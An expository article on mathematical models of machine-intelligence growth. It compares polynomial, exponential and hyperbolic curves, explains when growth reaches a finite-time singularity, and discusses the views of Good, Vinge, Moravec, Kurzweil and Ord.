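# Growth types for machine intelligence over time: polynomial, exponential and hyperbolic curves and what each implies for a singularity

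## Machine intelligence as a curve over time

Growth models of machine intelligence treat the capability of AI systems as a quantity that follows a curve over time. Some curves rise forever but remain finite at every date, while others become infinite at a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Computer scientists have built such models since the 1980s, and economists more recently, mostly to work out what could happen if AI systems did much of the work of building better AI systems.

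Let A(t), the capability level, measure how capable AI systems are at time t. It might be a test score, the length of the tasks a system can finish, or the amount of useful work a system does with a given amount of computing. People disagree about which measure to use, and the choice can change the shape of the curve, but the arithmetic of growth is the same for all of them.

The rate of increase is the slope of the curve, or the number of points A gains per year. The relative growth rate is that slope divided by the current level, so a system at level 100 gaining 50 points a year has a relative growth rate of 50% a year. The doubling time is the time A takes to double from its current level. The three invented curves below all start at 100 and are at 200 two years later.

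| Years from start | Straight line | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| 3.5 | 275 | 336 | 800 |
| 3.9 | 295 | 386 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 300 | 400 | no finite value |

The straight line, which is the simplest polynomial, gains 50 points every year. Its relative growth rate starts at 50% a year but has fallen to 25% by level 200, and its doubling time stretches from two years (100 to 200) to four (200 to 400). The exponential keeps the same relative growth rate throughout, about 35% a year, and therefore the same doubling time of two years. (A rate of 35% at every instant compounds to a gain of 41% over a full year.)

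The hyperbola starts as the slowest of the three, at 25% a year. But its relative growth rate rises to 50% at level 200 and to 100% at level 400, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before: two years, one year, six months, three months. Any number of these intervals adds up to less than four years, so the curve passes every finite level before year four.

### Feedback as an equation

The usual reason for expecting machine intelligence to follow anything like the last column is feedback, since better AI systems may help to build still better ones sooner. Modellers express this with a differential equation, a rule connecting a quantity to its own rate of change. Here, the current level of intelligence sets the speed of further growth. Given such a rule and a starting level, one can trace the whole curve by finding the speed at the current level, letting the level rise at that speed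 for a moment, and repeating from the new level. Shorter moments give a more accurate curve.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a population of animals. Twice as many animals produce twice as many young, so the population grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its size. The constant of proportionality is the birth rate minus the death rate. The straight line in the table has no feedback, so it rises 50 points a year at any level. On the hyperbola, doubling the level quadruples the speed, from 25 points a year at level 100 to 100 at level 200 and 400 at level 400. Economists speak of increasing returns when doubling the level more than doubles the speed. Increasing returns that persist can make growth outpace every exponential, but they produce a singularity only if they are strong enough.

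In AI, this feedback is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems. Ord uses the term whether humans still do nearly all of the work or none of it, and gives modest examples that already exist, such as an AI system discovering a more efficient way to multiply matrices and AI writing code for new AI systems. A feedback equation reduces all of this to a single relationship between A and the rate at which A grows. In its simplest form, the equation has no terms for research budgets, the number of human researchers or the months it takes to train a new model, so its solution is only as reliable as the assumption that these factors matter little or change along with A.

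### Where the question came from

The idea of an explosion came before the equations. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The best-known version of the argument is in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain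 how to control it.

Those steps don't determine how fast intelligence grows. Suppose the first machine scores 100, the second 150, the third 175, and every further gain is half the previous one. Each machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none ever reaches 200. If the gains instead stay constant but each design takes twice as long as the last, progress keeps slowing. An explosion requires a further assumption about how much each generation of machines contributes and how soon it arrives, which growth models make explicit.

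The word "singularity" came from a sentence about technological progress that did not mention thinking machines. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Later writers credit the word to von Neumann, although Ulam's sentence does not make clear which of the two men used it.

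Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas in *Technological Singularity*. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He read von Neumann as thinking only of ordinary technical progress, which without superhuman minds would end in a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed.

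### What people mean by a singularity

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg collected nine meanings of "singularity" from the literature and complained that writers, including Vinge, conflate them. He found that writers also disagree on whether the event would be local or global, and on whether it would unfold at the pace of computers or of history. The nine meanings include some very different claims about growth.

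The strictest is infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time. This is the mathematical singularity, a finite date t\* at which a model's curve becomes infinite, as the hyperbola in the table does at year four. Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who thought it plausible as a forecast. The one possible exception he gave was Frank Tipler, in whose theory the amount of information is infinite at the final moment of a collapsing universe.

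Far more people have a fast but finite rise in mind. Four of Sandberg's meanings belong here: accelerating technological change, which he associates with the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil; technology that speeds up its own improvement; Good's intelligence explosion; and simply the arrival of superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, which leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This doesn't require any quantity to become infinite, or even progress to accelerate. Sandberg describes a case in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from far below. People are bad at distinguishing levels of intelligence below their own, so they notice little until machines approach the narrow human range,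 which the machines soon pass.

Vinge also used "singularity" for a limit on prediction, a point at which people have to discard their old models. He reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" beyond which they could not extrapolate. This claim is about what forecasters can predict, so measuring A could not settle it. A steep exponential might make the future this hard to predict, but so might a single strange invention during otherwise steady progress.

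The other meanings of "singularity" on Sandberg's list fit none of these descriptions. Some writers mean a shift to a new form of organisation, and others mean a crisis caused by growing complexity. Still others mean the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth begins to slow down, which is close to the opposite of infinite progress.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, uses "singularity" only for an infinite change in some observable quantity in finite time (*Can Intelligence Explode?*, 2012). He defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise of intelligence far beyond the human level, and an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time, so an explosion can happen without a singularity. He separates both from a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, because faster thinking is not automatically better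 thinking. Vinge had similarly argued that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand dog years may still not arrive at one human insight. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but that turning the whole planet into the most efficient computer possible would come reasonably close to one.

### Why "exponential" is the wrong word for a singularity

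Popular accounts usually describe the intelligence explosion as exponential. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, an article from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes Good's idea as "an exponential increase" in machine intelligence, and Vinge himself wrote of "an exponential runaway". In everyday speech "exponential" just means very fast, but an exponential curve in the mathematical sense has no singularity at any date.

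The exponential in the table doubles every two years. After a century it has doubled fifty times and is about a quadrillion times its starting value, which is still finite. Each later doubling also takes two years, so the infinitely many doublings needed to reach infinity would take forever. The same would be true if it doubled every hour, because only finitely many hours pass before any given date.

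So a forecaster who expects a singularity in the strict sense because of an exponential trend is mistaken. One who expects a fast but finite rise may well be right, but to get a date they have to choose a threshold, such as the human level, and see when the curve crosses it. Fitting a hyperbola to data gives a date without choosing a threshold, because the date t\* is part of the curve.

Although the public associates Kurzweil with the singularity, he preferred a curve that stays finite. Ord points to a 2003 exchange in which Kurzweil favoured a curve that outruns every exponential without ever becoming infinite, because he found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Modellers typically expect the curve to stop fitting before t\*, when limits that the equation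 leaves out begin to matter. They claim only that a hyperbola may describe progress better than an exponential for a while, and that even a short period can cover a very large range of capability. Sandberg compares these models to theories of gravity, whose equations also contain singularities. Those singularities mark the limits of where the theories apply, and physicists have not abandoned the theories because of them.

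It matters which curve is right even if nothing ever becomes infinite. In the table, the exponential and the hyperbola are equal at the start and at year two, but at year 3.9, when both are still finite, the hyperbola is about ten times as high.

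## Polynomial, exponential and hyperbolic growth defined

The straight line, the exponential and the hyperbola compared so far all solve the same equation, with a different value of one number:

dA/dt = k · A^r

The left side is the speed at which the capability level A rises. On the right, k is a positive constant that scales the speed, and r is the returns exponent, which sets how strongly the current level speeds up further growth. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r, so r = 0 gives the straight line, r = 1 the exponential and r = 2 the hyperbola. Values in between give other curves, such as r = 1/2, where doubling A raises the speed by 41%.

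Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate, k · A^(r−1). This rate falls as A grows if r is below 1, stays at k if r is 1, and rises with A if r is above 1. Ord calls the power law a natural and convenient way to cover all these cases, but also a very specific one. Other equations allow growth faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic.

### Where a value of r could come from

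The argument for a singularity that Hutter finds most compelling goes back to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Hutter quotes it in the wording of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Once their speed has doubled, they do two years' worth of work in one year, then the next two years' worth in six months, and so on. If A is computing speed, the researchers work at a speed proportional to A, so the relative growth rate of A is also proportional to A. The absolute growth rate is therefore proportional to A², and r = 2.

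The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead takes twice as much work as the one before, researchers who are twice as fast need just as long as last time, so the doubling time stays constant and r = 1. If each doubling takes about 2.8 times as much work, each one takes longer than the last and r = 1/2. In this simple model, r is above 1 whenever the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two. Ord points out that sustaining Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, has taken increasing amounts of labour. This counts against r = 2 but doesn't show whether r is above or below 1.

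### Solving the equation

The equation is easy to solve in terms of A^(1−r). By the chain rule, A^(1−r) changes at the rate (1−r) · A^(−r) · dA/dt. Substituting k · A^r for dA/dt cancels the powers of A and leaves the constant (1−r) · k, so A^(1−r) is a linear function of time.

With r = 1/2, the quantity on the straight line is the square root of A. It rises steadily, and A is its square. With r = 2, the quantity is 1/A, and because 1−r is now negative, it falls. A straight line that falls at a steady rate hits zero at a definite date, and as 1/A goes to zero, A goes to infinity. The hyperbola has a singularity for no deeper reason than this. (With r = 1, A^(1−r) is always 1 and the method gives nothing, but the logarithm of A takes its place and rises at the constant rate k.)

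Let A0 be the level at time zero and g0 the relative growth rate at that moment, which equals k · A0^(r−1). For every r except 1, the solution is

A(t) = A0 · [1 + (1−r) · g0 · t]^(1/(1−r))

Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, reached the same formula from a different starting point. They looked for a kind of regular growth broader than the exponential, and proposed growth in which the relative growth rate declines at a percentage rate proportional to its own level. The constant of proportionality, the damping coefficient, is 1−r, which is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for linear growth.

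Growth is **polynomial** when r is below 1. For large t, A then rises as a power of time with degree 1/(1−r), which is 1 for r = 0, 2 for r = 1/2 and 10 for r = 0.9. The name is slightly loose, since most values of r give a degree that isn't a whole number. If r is negative, the degree is below 1. For example, A grows like the square root of time when r = −1.

When r = 1, growth is **exponential** and the solution is A(t) = A0 · e^(g0·t). The formula above approaches this curve as r approaches 1 from either side.

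**Hyperbolic growth (r above 1).** The bracket now shrinks with time, and one can rewrite the solution to show when it reaches zero:

A(t) = A0 · (1 − t/t\*)^(−1/(r−1)), where t\* = 1/((r−1) · g0)

Only r = 2 gives the hyperbola of school geometry, but modellers call the whole family hyperbolic.

### Three curves with the same start

Three systems start at level 1, initially grow at a rate of 50% a year, and differ only in r. After t years, the level is (1 + t/4)² if r = 1/2, e^(t/2) if r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2) if r = 2.

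The curves are hard to tell apart at first, standing at 1.27, 1.28 and 1.33 after six months. After a year they stand at 1.56, 1.65 and 2, and from then on they differ greatly. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) noted in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that a hyperbola with r = 2 rises very slowly when the singularity is far off and at one stage "might be mistaken for exponential".

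| Years needed to reach | Quadratic, r = 1/2 | Exponential, r = 1 | Hyperbolic, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the start | 8.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 122 | 13.8 | 1.998 |
| 1,000,000 times | 3,996 | 27.6 | 1.999998 |
| Infinity | never | never | 2 |

The exponential curve takes as long to grow from a thousand times its starting value to a million times as it took to reach a thousand, because both stages require the same number of doublings. The quadratic curve takes almost 3,900 years for the second stage, and the hyperbolic curve takes about seventeen and a half hours. The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite 63 seconds after reaching a million times its starting value, which is too fast for any process that involves building or training something to follow.

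The quadratic still passes every level eventually. A straight line with the same start would too, though it would need nearly two million years to reach a million. Groth and colleagues complain that economists tend to treat anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation, even though growth can continue forever while its rate falls towards zero. They fitted their formula to GDP per person in a sample of OECD countries after the Second World War, and found damping coefficients from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany. In terms of r, these are 0.83 and −0.43. The German curve starts at 12.4% a year in 1951. If it continued for fifty years, growth would fall to about 1.3% a year, but income would be about five times as high as at the start. The fit was very good, though they don't claim that it beats the rival explanation, that these economies were settling down to exponential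 growth.

### Doubling times

The three types are easiest to recognise by how their doubling times change. In the example, successive doublings take:

| Doubling | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.66 years | 1.39 years | 1 year |
| 2 to 4 | 2.34 years | 1.39 years | 6 months |
| 4 to 8 | 3.31 years | 1.39 years | 3 months |
| 8 to 16 | 4.69 years | 1.39 years | 6 weeks |

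Under the power law, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. For example, the climb from 2 to 4 covers twice the distance of the climb from 1 to 2, and the speed is 2^r times as high at every corresponding point, so it takes 2/2^r times as long. This factor is 1.41 for the quadratic, 1 for the exponential and 1/2 for the hyperbola with r = 2.

The hyperbola reaches infinity by a finite date because its doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Here the sum, in years, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. After each term, the remaining distance to 2 equals the term just added, so the sum gets arbitrarily close to 2 but never passes it.

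Growth also reaches a singularity when r is only slightly above 1, but the doubling times shrink more slowly. With r = 1.1 and the same initial growth rate of 50% a year, the first doubling takes 1.34 years and each later one takes 93% as long as the one before. A change that small would be easy to overlook in real data, but the doubling times still add up to a finite total of 20 years.

On a hyperbolic curve, the date of the singularity can be calculated from r and the current doubling time. The singularity is always twice the current doubling time away if r = 2, and about fifteen times if r = 1.1. A forecaster who knows the doubling time precisely but is unsure about r therefore knows very little about the date.

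### The date of the singularity

In the formula t\* = 1/((r−1) · g0), t\* depends only on the exponent r and the initial relative growth rate g0. The unit of A does not affect t\*, because a relative growth rate of 50% a year is the same in any unit.

The date of the singularity depends on the initial condition. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, which fits such curves to population and economic data, uses the mathematicians' term "movable" for a singularity of this kind. In the r = 2 example, the system is at level 2 after one year and growing at 100% a year. Recalculating from there gives a wait of one more year, so the singularity still falls at year two. But if an accident at the one-year mark knocked the system back to level 1, the wait would again be two years, and the singularity would move to year three. The singularity in this model is therefore a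 projection from the current state, and anything the equation leaves out can shift it.

The model does not describe what happens afterwards. Putting t = 3 into 1/(1 − t/2) gives −2, which has no meaning as a capability level. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) tests an exponential against a hyperbolic curve and states that the essential difference is that the exponential is defined for all times, while the hyperbolic solution ceases to exist beyond the critical date.

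Polynomial growth has a similar problem when extended into the past. The quadratic in the example reaches zero four years before the start, whereas the exponential and the hyperbola approach zero but never reach it. The economists Hakenes and Irmen argued that only exponential growth is a plausible law for knowledge. Sandberg reports that they required knowledge never to become infinite at a finite date, which excludes r above 1, and never to start from nothing at a finite date, which excludes r below 1.

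Both halves of that argument have met the reply that a growth model need not hold for all time. Groth and colleagues defend polynomial growth by arguing that a growth pattern may hold for one historical period without holding for all of the past, and Sandberg defends hyperbolic growth by arguing that a highly simplified model need not hold for all of the future. Yet Groth and colleagues accept hyperbolic growth only as a description of passing phases, because it leads to infinite output in finite time. If the question is how AI might develop over a few years or decades, describing a passing phase may be enough, and Hakenes and Irmen's requirements exclude too much.

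### The singularity recedes as r falls to 1

In Moravec's 1999 models, knowledge grows at a speed set by the world's total computing power. Growth was exponential when computing power was proportional to knowledge, and it produced a singularity when computing power was proportional to the square of knowledge. Moravec expected the cases in between to be well-behaved. He could not solve them at first, and guessed that growth would become too rapid to compute just before a singularity appeared. The singularity appeared more easily than he had expected.

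Four years later he had a simple solution. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n, so that a large n means an exponent only slightly above 1. With k = 1 and a starting level of 1, the solution is

x(t) = (n/(n−t))^n

The singularity occurs at t = n, when the denominator reaches zero. The general formula gives the same date, since r−1 is 1/n and the initial relative growth rate is 1, or 100% per unit of time.

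| n | Exponent r | Date of singularity | Level at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 100 | 169 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1,000 | 150 |
| no finite n | 1 | never | 148 |

As n grows, the singularity moves later without limit, and at any fixed time the curve approaches the exponential e^t. Every exponent above 1 still produces a singularity. It disappears only when the exponent reaches exactly 1, as its date recedes to infinity, and the wild growth that Moravec had imagined at this boundary does not occur.

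Polynomials can approach the same exponential from below. With an exponent of 1 − 1/n, the solution is (1 + t/n)^n, a polynomial of degree n and the formula for interest compounded in instalments. For n = 100, it reaches about 132 at t = 5, compared with 148 for the exponential and 169 for the hyperbolic curve above it.

Exponential growth is therefore a boundary case. Ord notes that economists call it a "knife-edge" solution because it requires r to be exactly 1, and any deviation turns it into one of the other types. However, the type describes what a curve does if it continues forever, so when r is close to 1, growth can stay approximately exponential for a very long time.

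Suppose growth again starts at 50% a year. After twenty years, the level is about 13,800 times the start with r = 0.99, 22,000 times with r = 1 and 37,600 times with r = 1.01. The curve with r = 0.99 is a polynomial of degree 100, and the one with r = 1.01 reaches a singularity in year 200, but for most purposes both can be treated as exponentials. By year 200, the exponential curve would have multiplied the starting level by a 44-digit number, so any ceiling on A would probably have stopped all three curves long before then.

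With the same start but r further above 1, the singularity comes much sooner, in year 20 if r = 1.1 and in year 4 if r = 1.5. If all we know is that r is above 1, the model has a singularity, but it could be a few years away or many centuries. Telling 0.99 from 1.01 would require measurements far better than any that exist for AI. Ord describes current measurements of machine intelligence as rough and noisy, and expects that if the true value is near 1, it will be extremely hard to tell from data which way the curve will go.

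## When growth reaches infinity in finite time

Under the power law dA/dt = k · A^r, growth has a singularity if r is above 1 and otherwise does not. But nobody knows whether AI progress follows a power law. Suppose instead only that the speed of growth depends in some way on the current level:

dA/dt = f(A)

The function f might be a power of A, but it might also contain logarithms, flatten out, or fall back to zero. A single calculation shows which of these functions lead to a singularity.

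### Adding up the climb

At level A the curve rises at speed f(A), so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). A system gaining 50 points a year, for instance, needs about a fiftieth of a year for the next point. Adding up these small times gives the duration of the climb from the starting level A0 to a higher level A1:

t(A1) = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to A1

Letting A1 increase without limit gives the time needed to reach infinity:

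t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to ∞

If this integral is finite, the curve passes every finite level before t\*, and growth is singular; otherwise, the curve stays finite at every date. For a singularity, f must also be positive at every level from A0 upwards, because a curve cannot climb past a level where its speed is zero. Ord calls the finite integral the blow-up condition. Together with positive f, it is necessary and sufficient for a singularity.

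In the earlier hyperbolic example, which starts at level 1 and grows at 50% a year, f(A) is A²/2. The climb to level A1 takes 2 − 2/A1 years, which is less than two years however high A1 is. For the exponential with the same start, f(A) is A/2 and the climb takes 2 · log A1 years, which has no upper limit. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

Mathematicians usually name the criterion after W. F. Osgood. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa, 2010) calls it "Osgood's test" and cites a paper of 1898, while *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) uses the more cautious "Osgood-type condition". The caution is justified because Osgood's paper dealt with a different question. As Fjordholm (2018) explains in *Sharp uniqueness conditions for one-dimensional, autonomous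 ordinary differential equations*, Osgood gave a condition for an equation to have only one solution from a given start, and it involves the integral of 1/f near a level where f is zero. For example, if f(A) = √A and A starts at zero, A can stay there forever or leave at any moment and rise as t²/4, with t measured from that moment, because the climb from zero to any positive level takes a finite time. The test for a singularity uses the same integral, but taken up to infinity instead of down to zero.

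The test can also account for outside influences, such as a changing research budget. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues multiply f(A) by a factor that varies with time, and show that A reaches infinity in finite time only if the factor's total over all future time exceeds the original integral. In the hyperbolic example the integral is 2. If the factor starts at 1 and shrinks by a third every year, its total is about 2.5, and the singularity moves from year 2 to about year 4.1. If the factor halves every year instead, its total is only about 1.4, and A never exceeds 3.6 times its starting level.

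Comparing f(A) with powers of A often shows whether growth reaches infinity in finite time, without calculating an integral. According to *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017), a singularity requires the relative growth rate f(A)/A to rise without limit, and is certain if f grows at least as fast as some power of A with an exponent greater than 1, such as A^1.01. The requirement holds for reasonably smooth functions, but a function with very narrow dips can produce a singularity without meeting it. Some functions outgrow every multiple of A but grow more slowly than every such power, and for these neither comparison gives an answer.

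### Faster than exponential, but always finite

The simplest function in this gap is f(A) = A · log A. The relative growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential, meaning that A eventually overtakes every exponential.

To solve the equation, it helps to follow log A instead of A. The logarithm of any growing quantity rises at that quantity's relative growth rate, which here is log A itself. So log A grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential:

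A(t) = A0^(e^t)

This is double-exponential growth. A must start above 1 so that log A is positive. The curve has no singularity, because e^t is finite at every date.

The reason is that the doubling times shrink too slowly. Starting from level 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 years, the next 0.41 and the next 0.29, and after that the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. A thousand doublings take 6.9 years and a million take 13.8, but no finite time is enough for infinitely many.

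With f(A) = A · (log A)², the nth doubling takes about 1.44/(n(n+1)) years instead. These times add up to 1.44 years, so there is a singularity again. Shrinking doubling times therefore produce a singularity only if their sum is finite.

### Moravec's ladder of logarithms

Moravec explored this border in 2003, after finding that every power above 1 produces a singularity. He replaced the extra power with a factor of 1 + log x, where x is the level of knowledge and starts at 1:

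dx/dt = x · (1 + log x), with the solution x(t) = e^(e^t − 1)

He described the result as a "vastly fast double exponential, but without a singularity". Squaring the factor gave e^(t/(1−t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Raising the factor to the smaller power (n+1)/n put the singularity at t = n, so a larger n delayed it, as it had for powers of x.

A change of variable explains the resemblance. If we call the factor y, so that y = 1 + log x, then the rate of change of y equals the relative growth rate of x. That rate is y if the factor stands alone and y^((n+1)/n) if Moravec raises it to that power. So y obeys the earlier power law, and x becomes infinite exactly when y does.

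Moravec then multiplied by a further factor, 1 + log(1 + log x), and got a triple exponential with no singularity. Raising this last factor to a power above 1 brought the singularity back, so he added another logarithm instead, and so on. Whether a curve has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows in the meantime. All these curves start at level 1 with a relative growth rate of 100% per unit of time. At t = 1, the ordinary exponential has reached 2.7, the double exponential 5.6, the triple exponential 97 and the quadruple exponential a number with 42 digits, yet none of them has a singularity. The hyperbolic curve x(t) = (100/(100−t))^100 starts the same way and has only reached 2.7 at t = 1, but it becomes infinite at t = 100.

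He wondered what the product would approach if the ladder went on forever, perhaps a function "infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity". His factors give no such function, because the later ones approach 1 so slowly that the product becomes infinite at every level above 1.

Ord sets out the types in a table, of which this is a shortened version, with constants left out:

| Speed f(A) | Level A(t) grows like | Singularity? |
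|---|---|---|
| 1/A | √t | no |
| constant | t | no |
| √A | t² | no |
| A | e^t | no |
| A · log A | e^(e^t) | no |
| A · log A · log(log A) | e^(e^(e^t)) | no |
| A · (log A)² | e^(1/(t\* − t)) | yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t\* − t)^1000 | yes |
| A² | 1/(t\* − t) | yes |
| e^A | −log(t\* − t) | yes |

Ord points out that two of the singular cases, A · (log A)² and e^A, are not hyperbolic. If each starts at level 1 and initially grows at 50% a year, both become infinite at year two, as does the hyperbola with r = 2. The first case uses 1 + log A in place of log A so that it can start at 1. One week before year two, the hyperbola has reached 104, the e^A curve 5.6, and the squared-logarithm curve a 45-digit number.

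At a given time before the singularity, the weakest feedback gives the highest curve. The time left at any level is the integral of 1/f from that level to infinity. If f is barely large enough for a singularity, even very high levels take a while to pass, so the curve must already be enormously high with a week to go. With e^A, all levels above 10 together take about two hours, and the curve is only at 19 one second before the singularity.

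### Kurzweil's case for A · log A

The ladder came from a discussion between Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil about what equation the growth of knowledge should follow. Vinge's 1993 essay contained no equations, but Moravec supplied some in February 1999, starting from the idea that independent inventions multiply each other's effect. A faster sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a denser kind of circuit might each double a computer's power, so together they multiply it by eight. Computing power V therefore rises exponentially with knowledge W. If people do the research at a steady pace, W rises in a straight line and V follows Moore's law. If computers do the research at a speed proportional to V, then dW/dt = e^W, the last case in the table.

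Moravec soon judged this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and a growing store of knowledge takes more computing to search. But weaker versions, in which V grows only as the exponential of √W or even of W^(1/4), still had a singularity. The squared case, V = W², would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

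In the published exchange, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds" that knowledge should grow at a speed equal to its size, A, raised to a power above 1. He proposed A · log A instead, with the example of a network. Doubling the number of internet users, n, doubles the number of people served, but he thought the internet's value to each of them rises only as the logarithm of n. The total value is then n · log n, compared with n² under Metcalfe's law, a well-known rule of thumb for the value of networks.

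Ord derived the same equation before finding Kurzweil's version. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's output is proportional to log A because they benefit slightly from one another's work, their combined output is proportional to A · log A.

These arguments make the equation plausible, but Kurzweil's example concerns the value of a network, and he must still assume that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to that value. It would also be hard to distinguish n · log n from n raised to a power slightly above 1. Between one million and two million users, n · log n rises by a factor of 2.10, as does n^1.07, and growth at a speed proportional to n^1.07 leads to a singularity. Kurzweil rejected such powers partly because he could not believe in infinite information. That is a reason to expect any equation that reaches infinity to fail eventually, but it does not favour the logarithm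 over the power at levels where both are finite.

Kurzweil derived a double exponential another way in 2001. He assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to both itself and computing resources, and that these resources grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg asks why resources should not depend on knowledge too, since knowledge presumably makes the economy richer, and argues that any such feedback would produce a singularity. He is right if resources rise as any positive power of knowledge, however small, because the total exponent is then above 1. But his claim is slightly too strong, because if resources rise only as the logarithm of knowledge, the growth rate is again A · log A and the curve remains finite.

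### Is exponential growth a knife-edge?

Calling exponential growth a knife-edge suggests that it is very unlikely, because if r could be any number in some range, the chance that it equals exactly 1 would be zero. By the same reasoning, A · log A looks even less likely, since no value of r produces it.

Ord replies that this argument depends mostly on the power law. Someone who doesn't know the form of f should give some weight to A · log A as a whole, even if the function is missing from a family someone else picked. One can defend exponential growth in a similar way. Ord's population of animals has r = 1 because of how animals reproduce, not by chance.

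The fragility of exponential growth also depends on what changes. If f(A) is A + √A or A + 100, growth is still exponential in the long run because the added term becomes negligible compared with A. Ord notes that small constants and random wobbles rarely change the growth type as long as f stays positive. A lasting change in the exponent does change it, and the knife-edge argument covers only this kind of change.

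Ord still regards the zone between exponential and singular growth as narrow in these models, because a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of it. He thinks the zone becomes much wider once improvement comes in discrete cycles. Even in the narrow case, leaving the zone may have no effect for a very long time. If such a tendency turns A · log A into A^0.99 · log A, growth is slower than exponential in the long run, but its relative rate keeps rising until A reaches about 10^43.

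For the same reason, measurements over a limited range cannot settle whether growth is singular. At any given level, A · log A behaves like a power law with exponent 1 + 1/log A, and A · (log A)² like one with exponent 1 + 2/log A. At a level of 22,000, these exponents are 1.1 and 1.2. Both fall towards 1 as A grows, but only A · (log A)² produces a singularity. Ord treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for singular growth, because the behaviour of f at higher levels can still reverse the outcome. Rising growth rates are even weaker evidence. In his example, a capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the level would follow e^(0.05·t²), with t in months, and would be about 1,300 times the start after a year, but it would never become infinite.

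### Infinity in a finite world

The most common objection to singular models is that nothing real becomes infinite. Hakenes and Irmen took their version of this objection from the growth theorist Robert Solow. Sandberg observes that published growth models usually avoid explosive growth by choosing equations that rule it out.

Hakenes and Irmen's conclusion that knowledge must grow exponentially also depends on the power law. They require that knowledge neither reach infinity nor start from zero at a finite date, so the integral of 1/f must diverge both as A approaches zero and as A approaches infinity. Among powers of A, only the first power meets both requirements. But A · (1 + log(1 + A)) also meets them, since it behaves like A near zero and like A · log A at high levels, and it produces double-exponential growth. So even if one accepts both requirements, growth need not be exponential.

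If a singularity only marks the limit of a model, as Sandberg and Ord hold, the date t\* still provides some information, because something missing from the equation must take over before then. For example, Ceballos-Lira and colleagues apply Osgood's test to the growth of cracks in metal. A crack lengthens faster the longer it already is, and in their worked case the equation makes its length infinite at a finite date. A real crack in an aircraft wing would cross the whole wing before that date. But the last stretch of growth is so quick that t\* may be only slightly later than the date on which the wing breaks, which would make it a useful warning.

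Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted singular curves to world population and economic data, go further. In a passage quoted by Sandberg, they write that singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition", a sudden change of regime like water turning to steam. The mathematics doesn't imply a sudden change. The factor missing from the model may take over suddenly, as when the wing breaks, or slow growth gently long before t\*. World population followed a hyperbola until about 1970 and then fell below it, with no sudden break at the singularity.

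The finite-world objection also applies to exponential growth, which eventually exceeds any finite limit, though later than hyperbolic growth does. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer an exponential to a hyperbola as a description of the years before the limit takes effect.

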